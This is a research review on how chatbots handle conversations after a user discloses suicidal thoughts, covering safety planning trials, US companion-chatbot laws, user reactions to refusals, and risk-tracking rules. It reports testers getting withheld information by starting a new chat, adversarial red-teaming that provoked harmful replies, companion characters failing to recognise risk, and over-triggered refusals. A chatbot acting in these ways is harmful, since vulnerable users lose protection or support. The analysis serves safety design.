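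Still, partial step-down seems the best of the three. It lets the conversation move on without treating the change of subject as proof that the danger has passed. If the agent overreacts to the books, it only asks one unnecessary question. Claude Opus 5.5 did something similar in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, though nobody knows whether this makes users safer.

### What follow-up care suggests

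Services for suicidal people often have a clinician help them make a plan before they go home, then contact them again later. The best-studied version is the Safety Planning Intervention, in which patient and clinician write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

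The best-known study, by Stanley and colleagues in 2018, covered 1,640 emergency patients in hospitals for American veterans. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that patients who received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behavior over six months than those who received usual care. They were also about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

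*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial. It recruited 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal intent in the past month, and followed the 655 who were released. One group received a planning session in jail and then phone calls from the same clinician over six months. The other received monitoring and, if needed, an emergency referral. The trial counted suicide events, which included attempts, preparatory acts and suicide-related hospital stays. Over a year, the planning group had 1.82 events per person, 42% fewer than the comparison group's 3.11. Only three people are known to have died by suicide, too few to show an effect on deaths.

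The comparison group in this trial received care close to what most chatbots' protective modes offer, in which someone watches for danger and refers the person if it appears. The planning group did better with an average of only 2.36 calls in six months. The benefit seems to be mainly fewer repeated events. The share of people with no suicide event was almost the same in both groups, at 45% with planning and 47% without, but 3.5% of the planning group had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of the comparison group. Follow-up may therefore matter most for people whose risk keeps returning.

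Other studies point the same way, though less strongly. Brown University (2017) reported a trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight emergency departments. Screening, safety planning and phone check-ins lowered the relative risk of a new attempt by 20% and the total number of attempts by 30%. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a pooled estimate of 43% less suicidal behavior among adults with safety planning, but describes the evidence for young people as more limited. But the randomized trials in *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* showed no significant effect on attempts or suicidal thoughts.

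Brief messages are the form of follow-up that software could copy most easily, but their record is mixed. Services send letters, postcards or emails that typically offer encouragement and remind the person of their reasons for living. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* lists a trial of phone calls and a trial of crisis postcards, neither of which reduced suicidal behavior. It also lists a trial in low- and middle-income countries in which an hour-long session followed by nine contacts reduced suicide deaths. Only one of the studies it covers used digital technology. A second review, *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, concludes that such contacts can help but that it is unclear why some work better than others.

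A chatbot could help a user write a safety plan and bring it up again later. The plan would be of some use even if the user never called a helpline, since it lists things they can do alone and people they already know. But *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* found that safety planning appeared to work better as part of wider care than on its own, and a plan made only with a chatbot lacks that care.

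The phone calls are harder for a chatbot to reproduce. The clinician called the patient, whereas a general-purpose chatbot mostly waits for the user to write. If the hypothetical user closes the window after mentioning the books, nobody follows up. The callers in the jail trial could also review the plan with a person they had met and connect that person with local services. They called weeks apart, so their results are weak evidence of how a check-in ten messages after a disclosure would work.

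### Why people decline help, and how to ask

Repeating a phone number doesn't address the many reasons users have for declining a referral, some of which are sensible. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because a call could lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Members of minority groups that face a higher risk of police violence may fear that a call will bring officers to the door. Stigma, cost, waiting lists or past experience of institutions deter others. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment.

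QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), a common form of gatekeeper training, teaches ordinary people to ask someone directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. One expert whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested thinking of chatbots as gatekeepers rather than as emergency services. The comparison fits in that gatekeepers need no clinical license and don't provide therapy. But a human gatekeeper is often a colleague, teacher or friend, who can sit with the person during the call and see them again the next day. QPR also ends with the referral, so it offers little guidance on the discussion of castles that follows.

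Chatbots mostly don't try to persuade users to call, and those in the audit rarely asked what stood in the user's way. A reply that asked might read: "Sure, let's talk about castles. Can I first ask if something about calling puts you off? Some people worry about who might get involved, and some have tried it and didn't find it useful."

The answer should change what the agent offers. Someone who dislikes the phone could use a text service, and someone who once waited an hour might prefer to message a friend. If a user fears the police, the agent should explain honestly that hotlines sometimes call emergency services when they judge the danger to be imminent, and should not promise that this won't happen. If the user ignores the question, the agent should probably let it go for now and move on to the castles, because pressing for an answer would add another barrier to seeking help.

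When a user accepts a referral, how the agent connects them to the service also matters. In a "warm handoff", a professional personally introduces the patient to the next service. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Whiteside would have a chatbot connect the user to 988 and keep suggesting ways to lower stress while they are on the line. Participants at a Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026 considered the warm handoff a largely unsolved design problem.

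### What guidance and law require

That workshop brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organizations and research, along with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. They wanted shared best practices for what chatbots should do during a crisis and "before and after" it. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can itself cause harm, because it may abandon someone at a dangerous moment. This is a reason not to end the chat after a referral, but it doesn't settle how cautious the agent should be if the chat continues.

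MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve American states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots by the middle of the year. It describes the crisis protocols in these laws as procedures for recognizing suicidal thoughts and directing users to help, a description that doesn't cover what happens afterward.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, fits that description. A company may not let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't mention declined referrals, changes of subject or a period of added caution. It doesn't specify whether a second expression of suicidal thoughts requires a second notice, and the remark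 about the books might not count as an expression at all. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referral notices they issued, but not what happened afterwards.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes a little further. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company's protocol must provide "additional intervention", which the company must determine using clinical best practices and expertise. Because this rule applies only to users who keep expressing such thoughts, it does not cover the invented user, who moves on to castles. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

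Earlier versions of the Oregon bill were stricter. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that the proposal would have required chatbots to refer the user and immediately interrupt the conversation. In an amended draft of February 16, the Oregon Legislative Assembly replaced the interruption with repeated referrals until the user no longer expressed suicidal thoughts. After that, users under 25 would have received the protections that the bill gives to minors, including limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence. The law would thus have required a partial step-down with no end date. Legislators dropped both requirements from the final text and left companies to work out the details with clinical advice.

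Oregon's law also covers fewer products than California's. To count as an AI companion under Oregon's law, a system must ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and meet several other criteria. An unprompted check-in during a chat about monasteries could meet the first criterion. It would be odd if companies avoided check-ins for this reason.

Washington's law takes effect on the same day as Oregon's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's the most prescriptive of the three West Coast laws. New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some states regulate other aspects of chatbots' conduct, such as Texas, which prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm, as the ABA Journal reports.

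California and Oregon both require companies to publish their protocols, so a company could include its own rule for the period after a referral. The "continuing support" section of Anthropic's published protocol says that Claude should remain supportive when users express distress and encourage them to connect with other people. The protocol gives no rule for a user who declines or for when the added caution should end.

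## How users experience the switch and what repair requires

Even if a published protocol specifies when an agent becomes cautious, users judge the change by how it feels in the conversation. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people who use chatbots for mental health support, and professionals in the field, how they saw a model's refusals. The researchers define a refusal as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user would expect, such as a flat "I can't help with that" or a change of topic. This includes a helpline message given in place of an answer, but also many replies unrelated to suicide, so the study is more about sudden changes of manner in general than about crisis responses.

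In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, 32 users and 21 professionals. Only 13 of the users had been refused while seeking support, so participants rated refusals in written scenarios based on news reports and Reddit posts. The researchers acknowledge that people mostly post about bad experiences. The scale ran from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) higher than the short-term ones (3.49).

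These averages are all close to neutral, and individual answers varied widely. The gap between users and professionals is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance in samples this small. The difference between the short and long term is more interesting because it suggests that a refusal can hurt at first and seem better later. But participants were imagining how someone would feel days or months afterwards. Nobody followed real users or measured whether their distress or risk changed.

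For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed a separate group of 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis. The results were more positive, with 79% satisfied with the occasion they remembered best. Only four described active suicidal thoughts, and people who had given up on chatbots were probably less likely to take part, but the survey still helps to balance scenarios drawn from complaints. A third of the respondents had chosen AI because they feared being judged by other people, so a safety message that sounds judgemental takes away one of their reasons for using it.

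### From expectation to aftermath

Tang and colleagues then interviewed six users and ten professionals, and divided the experience of a refusal into five phases:

1. The user forms expectations of the chatbot.
2. Something in the conversation triggers the refusal.
3. The user reads its wording.
4. The chatbot refers the user elsewhere.
5. The user deals with the aftermath.

One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, influenced partly by newspaper articles and partly by other people's enthusiasm. He was angry when it refused to discuss a topic, because a friend is "supposed to talk to me about everything". Another user felt "kind of betrayed" even though he knew he was dealing with a machine and its safety protocols.

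Safety interventions often fire by mistake. For example, a man in his late sixties or older remarked that one drink now tired him more than two or three had in his youth, and the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and he began to wonder what would happen to what he had told it.

How useful a referral is depends on whether the user has access to what it recommends. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and later found the advice useful. A disabled woman avoided the 988 line because of its privacy risks, and found suggestions such as a walk outside insensitive to people who can't take one.

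Tang and colleagues conclude that developers have to judge a refusal in light of the relationship that came before it. A stiff safety message does more damage coming from a chatbot that has spent months acting as an intimate friend than from a brisk assistant. This is an interpretation of 16 interviews, but it seems likely to be right, and it means that repair partly depends on choices made long before the crisis. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits early on. Users who already know that the agent will mention a helpline when a conversation seems worrying have less reason to feel ambushed.

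### Recognisable or gentle

The users distinguished hard refusals, which are plain system messages, from soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Both could feel like a withdrawal of support. Hard refusals made some users feel ashamed or seemed corporate to them. Soft refusals still looked like conversation, but one experienced user had learned to recognize their stock phrases and found them distancing.

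One user came to prefer hard refusals because "You know when it's happening". With a soft refusal, she had to work out whether something she said had changed the agent's manner. She thought newcomers might find soft refusals gentler. Hers is a single opinion, but it raises a problem for partial step-down. Like a silent switch of model, partial step-down gives the user few clues about what the agent is doing.

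In a much larger experiment, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but left out usable detail cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking made almost no difference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them.

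These findings are compatible, because the experienced user objected to disguise more than to softness. For example, an agent can discuss a medieval siege at length and say openly that it will leave out some details of how people died. But the experiment didn't study crisis conversations, and someone judging sample replies may react quite differently from someone who has just disclosed a wish to die.

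### Repair after a refusal

Some users later accepted the intervention. The man who had been angry at losing a friend said that ChatGPT "did the right thing" in telling him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. The user who had felt betrayed also accepted that the response was meant to be safe, but he was just as alone and still felt that nobody could help him. A third user took her questions to Gemini instead. When someone switches agents after a disclosure, any protective mode in the first agent does not carry over to the second.

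In psychotherapy, a rupture is a strain or break in the relationship between therapist and client, and repair is the work of acknowledging it and restoring trust. One of the professionals interviewed described having to escalate when a client intends suicide, and said that clients often feel this breaks their trust and some say they will never disclose anything again. The professional hoped to rebuild the relationship afterwards but doubted that an AI could do the same. This evidence comes mainly from one account, and the interviews don't show how often such repair succeeds.

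It is reasonable to doubt that a chatbot can repair a relationship as a therapist can. A therapist sees the client again the next week, remembers what happened, can explain the decision and has to answer for it, while a chatbot may have lost the whole episode by the next chat. A chatbot can still do some of what a therapist does in a repair. It can acknowledge that the change was jarring, explain why it happened, let the user be annoyed and then keep helping.

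The participants suggested several ways of doing this, including naming the system's limits instead of implying that the user had done something wrong. The woman who preferred hard refusals liked a message in which the companion app Replika apologised that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Such a message avoids blaming the user, but it has to be true. If a developer has decided that the model should never discuss the topic, "still learning" is false, and a regular user will eventually notice that nothing changes. It would be better for the agent to say that it can make mistakes and that a person should therefore be involved.

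She also proposed a "listening mode", in which the user could keep writing while the AI stopped answering in its usual voice. The user wouldn't feel cut off, but they might be describing their distress to a system that barely responds. The developer would therefore need to keep monitoring for signs of danger and have the AI start responding again if any appeared.

One professional wanted structured check-ins, where the chatbot gives the user a list of contacts and later asks whom they called. If they called nobody, it suggests pausing to make the call. This relies on users not wanting to disappoint an AI they have a relationship with. It might work, but it could equally teach them to lie about having called or to avoid the chatbot. Asking what made the call difficult would make either outcome less likely.

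Repair also has to cover cases where the safety intervention was wrong. In a forum post called *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a ChatGPT user complained that helpline messages kept interrupting autobiographical conversations and made their distress worse. The user's requests included a way to report mistaken interventions. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a report button would help the company count these errors.

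### The case against abrupt refusal

The most developed proposal for repair is *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a viewpoint article by Ni and Yang (December 2025). It introduces the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules suddenly end an emotionally charged conversation. The harm is secondary because it comes from the protective measure rather than the original problem.

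They argue by analogy with therapy. People confide in chatbots and come to feel safe with them. Professional ethics forbids therapists from abandoning clients by ending treatment suddenly and without a transition, because this can cause distress and mistrust, especially in people with a history of rejection. If a chatbot has come to play a similar part in someone's life, a sudden cut-off might leave them ashamed, isolated and less willing to seek help elsewhere.

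Ni and Yang's argument rests on little evidence. Their central case is one anonymised post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted. The article also cites earlier research in which users called such guardrails unpleasant or arbitrary. This evidence doesn't separate the harm caused by the refusal from the distress the user already felt, which Ni and Yang say future research must do. They also concede that a chatbot and its user lack the shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability of real therapy, so the analogy may not apply.

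The article mainly discusses conversations that stop, but agents vary in whether they end the conversation. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of company policies, Google's approach to Gemini in early 2026 was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. By contrast, the scripted conversations in the audit by Nepal and colleagues continued through the declined referrals and the history questions. In conversations like these, the user experiences the rupture as a change in the agent's manner, which is probably milder than a cut-off but harder to interpret.

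Ni and Yang's remedy is the Compassionate Completion Standard, a sequence of ten steps. Before any crisis, the agent explains that it has safety rules. If it detects risk, it slows the conversation down instead of stopping it, responds to the user's feelings and says in ordinary language that a rule limits the topic. It offers two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone the user trusts, while keeping a steady, caring tone. Then it takes responsibility for the limit, for which the sample wording is "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Finally, it plans a next step with the user, checks that the plan suits them and says how the conversation can resume.

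Most of this is sensible, and the steps for taking responsibility and resuming cover a part of the conversation that most guidance omits. But ten steps are a lot for a user who has said "no thanks" and wants to go back to talking about castles. The sample text for the last step invites the user to come back and keep building on what works, which could make the chatbot a more attractive alternative to other people. Ni and Yang warn that the compassionate steps might prolong a dangerous conversation, and they call for randomised trials to test this. Yang Ni founded a company that works on AI and mental health, though the article promotes no product.

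Some evidence suggests that warmth can weaken a boundary. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on simulated users who became more emotional as the conversation went on. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but their empathy sometimes undermined the ethical guidance they were supposed to give, and breakdowns became more likely as the emotion rose. The simulated users were mostly justifying bad behaviour and were not suicidal. Even so, a designer who adds apologies and reassurance should check that the agent still withholds what it withheld before.

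### Two ways back to the castles

Suppose the chatbot in the invented conversation gives the helpline number in a stock paragraph that sounds nothing like its other replies. The user says they would rather not call anyone and asks what the first castles were made of.

In one version, the chatbot resumes without mentioning the safety intervention: "Great question! Many early Norman castles were timber towers on mounds of earth, because timber was quick to build with."

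In the other, the agent acknowledges the safety message before answering: "Sure. That last message was stiffer than it needed to be. I gave you the number because what you told me sounded serious, and we can come back to it whenever you like. Many early Norman castles were timber towers on mounds of earth, because timber was quick to build with."

The cheerful version does exactly what the user asked, and some people would prefer it. But because it doesn't mention the disclosure, the user has to guess whether the chatbot forgot it or is avoiding the subject because the disclosure was unwelcome. Someone who already fears being a burden may well assume it was unwelcome.

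In the acknowledged version, the agent removes that doubt in three short sentences. It admits that the tone was wrong but does not apologise for the referral, since an apology would suggest that giving the number was a mistake. It gives a reason that doesn't blame the user, and leaves the subject open without asking for an answer. It then discusses castles as fully as in the other version.

The difference matters more when the user mentions giving away their books. After an hour of cheerful talk about history, a sudden question about suicide might make the user feel ambushed again. If the chatbot has already said that it took the disclosure seriously, the user can see why it is asking.

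The chatbot should probably give the acknowledgement only once. Repeating it with each new topic effectively repeats the referral that the user has already declined.

No published study has compared these two replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* notes that apologising and taking responsibility can affect people's trust in an AI system after it fails, but that research concerned ordinary failures. Nepal and colleagues did not record whether any chatbot acknowledged the earlier disclosure after the subject changed, so nobody knows how common either reply is.

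### In character or out of it

An AI history tutor can deliver a crisis response by dropping its jokes for a few minutes. This is harder for a companion app, where the user may be talking to a fictional character, such as a boyfriend or a pirate. The character can express concern in its own voice, or the system can step out of the role and speak plainly as an AI.

Alex Cardinell, founder of the companion app Nomi, argued for staying in character in a May 2024 podcast interview. Hepburn recounts in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that Cardinell wanted the companion to keep speaking as itself instead of using "corporate-speak", and to work out what would help the user most. One of the hosts, the journalist Casey Newton, thought it absurd to put character first when a company ought to step in and provide resources.

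Cardinell has a point about corporate language, which the users interviewed by Tang and colleagues also disliked. Abrupt changes can hurt people who are attached to a companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes Replika users who reported loss and betrayal after an update altered their companions' behaviour. About 37% of the users in one study had called their Replika a partner. But that update was a lasting change to the product, and a few plain sentences might do much less damage if the companion then returns to normal.

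The best reason for an agent to step out of character is that the user needs to know the concern is real. If a pirate captain says he is worried and mentions a helpline, the user could take it as part of the story. Some characters also mock the user or pretend to be licensed therapists, which no crisis response should do. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which draws design advice from simulated conversations with mental health chatbots, warns against mixing professional guidance with the language of friendship. It also recommends keeping the relationship consistent, and a sudden change of role would break that consistency. An app could reconcile stepping out with consistency by telling the user at the start that the character will step aside if something sounds serious.

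Leaving the decision to the character also looks risky because the character may not recognise the danger. In a study by Liao and colleagues, once simulated users moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, the three Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in only 17% to 28% of conversations, far fewer than before. Companions also offered themselves as a substitute for professional care almost three times as often. The researchers could not tell whether the character, the model's training or the product's design was responsible, and they did not test a version that stepped out of role.

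Stepping out of a role has a partial precedent. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing another persona. A crisis is at least as good a reason to step out of a role.

The system can interrupt in conversational language rather than in the style of a legal notice. It might say: "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. I'm an AI, and that sounded as if it was about you and not your character." It could then ask about safety and make the referral in the same voice. This would also suit the user who wanted refusals to be recognisable.

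The system should make its return to the role as visible as its exit. If the user wants to continue the story, the system can say that it is going back into character and will step out again if there is another safety concern. It should leave out whatever made the role dangerous. A character that mocked the user should not resume the mockery, and one that posed as a therapist should come back as something else. The character should also not disown the interruption. If a pirate character jokes that the company made him say all that, the user learns to ignore the next interruption.

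## Recognising renewed risk within and across conversations

An app that tells users it will interrupt the story again if something worrying comes up has to be able to recognise it. In the invented conversation, the warning sign is a passing remark about books, which matters because of what the user said earlier in the evening.

### How an earlier disclosure changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to work out how much it matters. The simplest version uses odds:

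odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone at risk is to give that cue than someone who isn't. If, for illustration, 10% of people at risk of suicide mentioned giving away their belongings in a given chat, and 1% of everyone else did, the ratio would be ten.

At the weekly rate of 0.15% that OpenAI reported, 1,500 of a million users would be at risk. The remark would come from 150 of them and from 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. The chance that a user who makes it is at risk is 150 in 10,135, or about 1.5%.

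Now suppose that 1,000 users have each said that they wish they could fall asleep and not wake up, and that 20% of them (another invented figure) are in danger that evening. The cue comes from 20 of the 200 at risk and 8 of the other 800, so a user who gives it has a 20 in 28 chance of being in danger, or about 71%. The cue is as strong as before, so the result differs only because the starting risk is different.

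An agent that asked everyone in the first group whether the remark was related to how they were feeling would question 10,135 people to reach 150. In the second group, it would question 28 to reach 20. One gentle question is a small burden, so 71% is easily enough to justify it. It may not be enough to justify notifying a friend or relative, since that would needlessly alarm someone close to 8 of those 28 people.

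The ordinary messages in between are also evidence. Someone who feels better is perhaps slightly more likely to ask about castles than someone still in danger. If each such message is 0.9 times as likely from a person at risk as from one who isn't, ten of them lower the 20% to about 8%, and the remark about the books then raises it to 47%. The agent is right to become a little less cautious as the history lesson goes on, but it has no reason to return to 0.15%. If the user hides distress well, the castle questions are equally likely either way, and the chance is still 20% after ten of them.

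This arithmetic is easy to misuse because multiplying the odds for each new cue assumes that the cues are independent, given whether the person is at risk. If the user also mentions that a neighbour is taking the cat and a cousin is taking the record collection, multiplying the odds by ten for each of the three cues would raise the probability of risk from 20% to 99.6%. But someone who is emigrating would say all three things for the same harmless reason.

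### A simple tracking rule

Nobody knows the true ratios for most of what people type, so a designer might settle for something cruder. The rule below is an illustration and not a description of any deployed system. A classifier gives each user message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system keeps a running value called caution:

caution now = the larger of (this message's score) and (0.8 × previous caution)

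The agent enters protective mode when caution reaches 0.7 and leaves when it drops below 0.3.

Suppose the opening disclosure scores 0.9 and the questions about castles score close to zero. Over the next five turns, caution falls to 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37 and 0.29, so the agent leaves protective mode on the fifth quiet turn. This result depends heavily on the decay factor of 0.8. With a factor of 0.9, the agent would stay in protective mode through all ten history questions in the audit by Nepal and colleagues and leave on the eleventh quiet turn.

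The gap between the two thresholds stops the agent from flickering in and out of protective mode. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. Imagine a user who alternates between castles and how bad the week has been:

| Message score | Caution | One threshold, at 0.7 | Enter at 0.7, leave below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Protective | Protective |
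| 0.40 | 0.60 | Ordinary | Protective |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | Protective | Protective |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | Ordinary | Protective |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | Protective | Protective |

With a single threshold, the agent changes its manner on every message, which would seem erratic to someone already unsure whether it is all right to tell a chatbot about this. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop the switching here, but it would also put the agent into protective mode for anyone who complained about their day.

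Two thresholds don't help the agent recognise the risk in the remark about books, though. Suppose the classifier scores that remark 0.4 when it reads it alone. If the remark comes after the fifth quiet turn, caution rises only to 0.4, well short of 0.7, and the agent keeps talking about monasteries. If it comes on the third quiet turn, it has no effect, because the faded caution from the disclosure (0.46) is already higher. The rule keeps the larger of the two values instead of combining old and new evidence as Bayes' rule does, so a user whose every message scored 0.6 would never trigger protective mode, however long that went on. The obvious fix is to let the classifier read the conversation so far when it scores a message, so that the same sentence about books might score 0.8 after a disclosure and 0.1 without one.

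The repaired version also fails when a user hides distress. Someone who writes cheerfully about siege engines for five turns gets low scores whether they have recovered or have decided not to mention their distress again. Slower fading would help a little, but it would also mean more caution towards everyone who has recovered.

Silence poses another problem, because the rule counts turns rather than time. Five quick questions might take four minutes, while periods of elevated suicidal thinking tend to last hours. If the user instead leaves after the first castle question and returns the next evening, caution is still at 0.58. A designer could make caution halve every twelve hours, however many messages arrive. It would then take 19 hours to fall from 0.9 to 0.3, which suits the four-minute user better. But the agent may no longer be cautious when the other user returns the next evening. The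 gap doesn't show whether that user slept well or had a terrible night, so the agent could ask how the night went.

### Reading messages together

Research on detection supports scoring messages in context, and context can lower the apparent risk as well as raise it. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) assembled 13,312 conversation segments from 1,406 people in public Telegram groups about suicide and labelled them using six risk categories. In one segment, a message looked alarming until a friend's next message showed that it was about losing a game, and experts rated the risk as low. A detector that had read only the first message would have over-escalated. In these Chinese-language group chats, friends explain each other's remarks, but a chatbot talking to one person may have to ask what the person meant.

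Reading the whole conversation seems to work reasonably well for judging whether risk is present. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated monitor and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but not always on the turn where it began.

Testing for hidden distress requires simulated users who don't volunteer it. The evaluation in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) gives each simulated user one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and separately a low, moderate or high tendency to disclose. A user in immediate danger may therefore say very little about it. Every conversation ends with a reply from the chatbot, so it can respond even to a last-minute disclosure. Conversations stop at 20 turns or 4,000 words, which would be enough for the invented evening but not for a chat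 that lasts months.

The agent's own replies also need monitoring. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for psychological risk factors in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. When a reply contained a risk factor, the next reply was more likely than usual to contain the same one, and different risk factors tended to appear in the same reply. A monitor that detects a risk factor in one reply therefore has good reason to check the next more closely, and it should not count clustered detections as independent warnings.

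*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) sorted 810 simulated conversations by how the chatbot's concerning behaviour changed over time. One group showed hardly any, while in others it built up gradually, appeared after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then declined. The sorting method produces as many groups as the researchers ask for, so the exact number means little, but these different patterns are a reason to keep checking the chatbot's behaviour after a good first reply.

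In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play therapy clients and try to provoke clinically harmful behaviour from chatbots. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and GPT-4o mini could revise its approach up to five times. It succeeded in 91% to 99.7% of attempts across eight models. Encouraging dependence and treating normal feelings as illness were among the easiest harms to provoke. Because the method deliberately searched for failures, these rates show that the weaknesses exist but not how often ordinary users encounter them. The same model also judged the results, which makes the exact figures less trustworthy. Still, an agent that handles a crisis well could then encourage the user to depend on it, and a monitor that reads only the user's messages could easily miss that danger.

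### Past risk and present risk

A crude detector may score "I was suicidal at nineteen" and "I am suicidal" alike because they share most of their words. Clinicians distinguish between the two. The screening version of the Columbia scale covers suicidal thoughts in the past month, but suicidal behaviour both over a lifetime and in the past three months. Past attempts still matter because people who have attempted suicide are more likely than others to do so again.

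In the earlier arithmetic, an old disclosure raises the starting probability less than a fresh one does. If the user had talked only about being suicidal at nineteen, a designer might start from 5% instead of 20%, and the remark about the books would raise the probability to about 34%. That still justifies a question, though perhaps a lighter one.

At least one model responded inconsistently to disclosures of past risk. In the role-played conversations that Judd and colleagues ran with OLMo-2, the model acknowledged the risk in its first reply 85% of the time when the client disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% of the time when the client disclosed past suicidal thoughts. The samples were small, but the uncertainty ranges (68% to 94% and 16% to 43%) don't overlap. The reported odds ratios imply a rate of a little under half when the client expressed hopelessness.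 It is hard to see a clinical reason for this order, since past suicidal thoughts bear directly on suicide. A person who mentions them and gets no acknowledgement may conclude that the subject is unwelcome.

The same model's odds of acknowledging risk rose by about 62% every two turns as clients disclosed more risk factors. Judd and colleagues tested whether the model acknowledged a disclosure, not whether it identified the danger as old.

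The distinction between past and current risk matters more once a system keeps notes. A note that reads "user has been suicidal" loses that distinction. A better one would record when the user mentioned being suicidal, what period they were talking about and whether they have since said that it passed.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A new chat normally starts with no earlier messages, and the caution level in the tracking rule resets to zero. Because of this gap, Common Sense Media's testers got information from Claude that it had just withheld in another chat. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to try to close the gap for ChatGPT.

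A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes, which OpenAI limits to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies. When a serious safety concern leads ChatGPT to draw on a note, it may calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how much earlier context to include, but OpenAI doesn't state in its announcement how many days it keeps each note.

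If the invented user asked about monastery libraries in a new chat the next day, ChatGPT could in principle connect the remark about the books with the earlier wish not to wake up. It would do so only if the first chat had seemed serious enough for a note and the remark seemed serious enough for ChatGPT to use that note. Either condition might fail if the user had expressed a passive wish and then talked about castles for an hour.

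OpenAI measured how often its models gave the intended safe response in deliberately difficult test conversations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, in the tests across conversations and models | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The results for single conversations also reflect better training and policies for reading context, so they do not measure the effect of the summaries alone.

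The announcement gives no base rates, so the percentages are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of test cases, which would leave most of them unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. The company also doesn't report how often it writes a note about someone who was never in danger. The Bayes example suggests that this could happen often.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying, because it could mean that most notes contain a small slip or that a few are badly wrong. If the scale starts at 1 and every note got either a 5 or a 1, about one in six would have got a 1. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but we can't rule out a meaningful number of serious errors from the average alone. Serious errors would include changing "my brother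 was suicidal" to "the user was suicidal" or dropping the words "at nineteen".

OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most people, who will never have a summary, but it is limited evidence about the experience of someone who has a mistaken one and can't work out why ChatGPT has become so careful with them.

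### What system cards add

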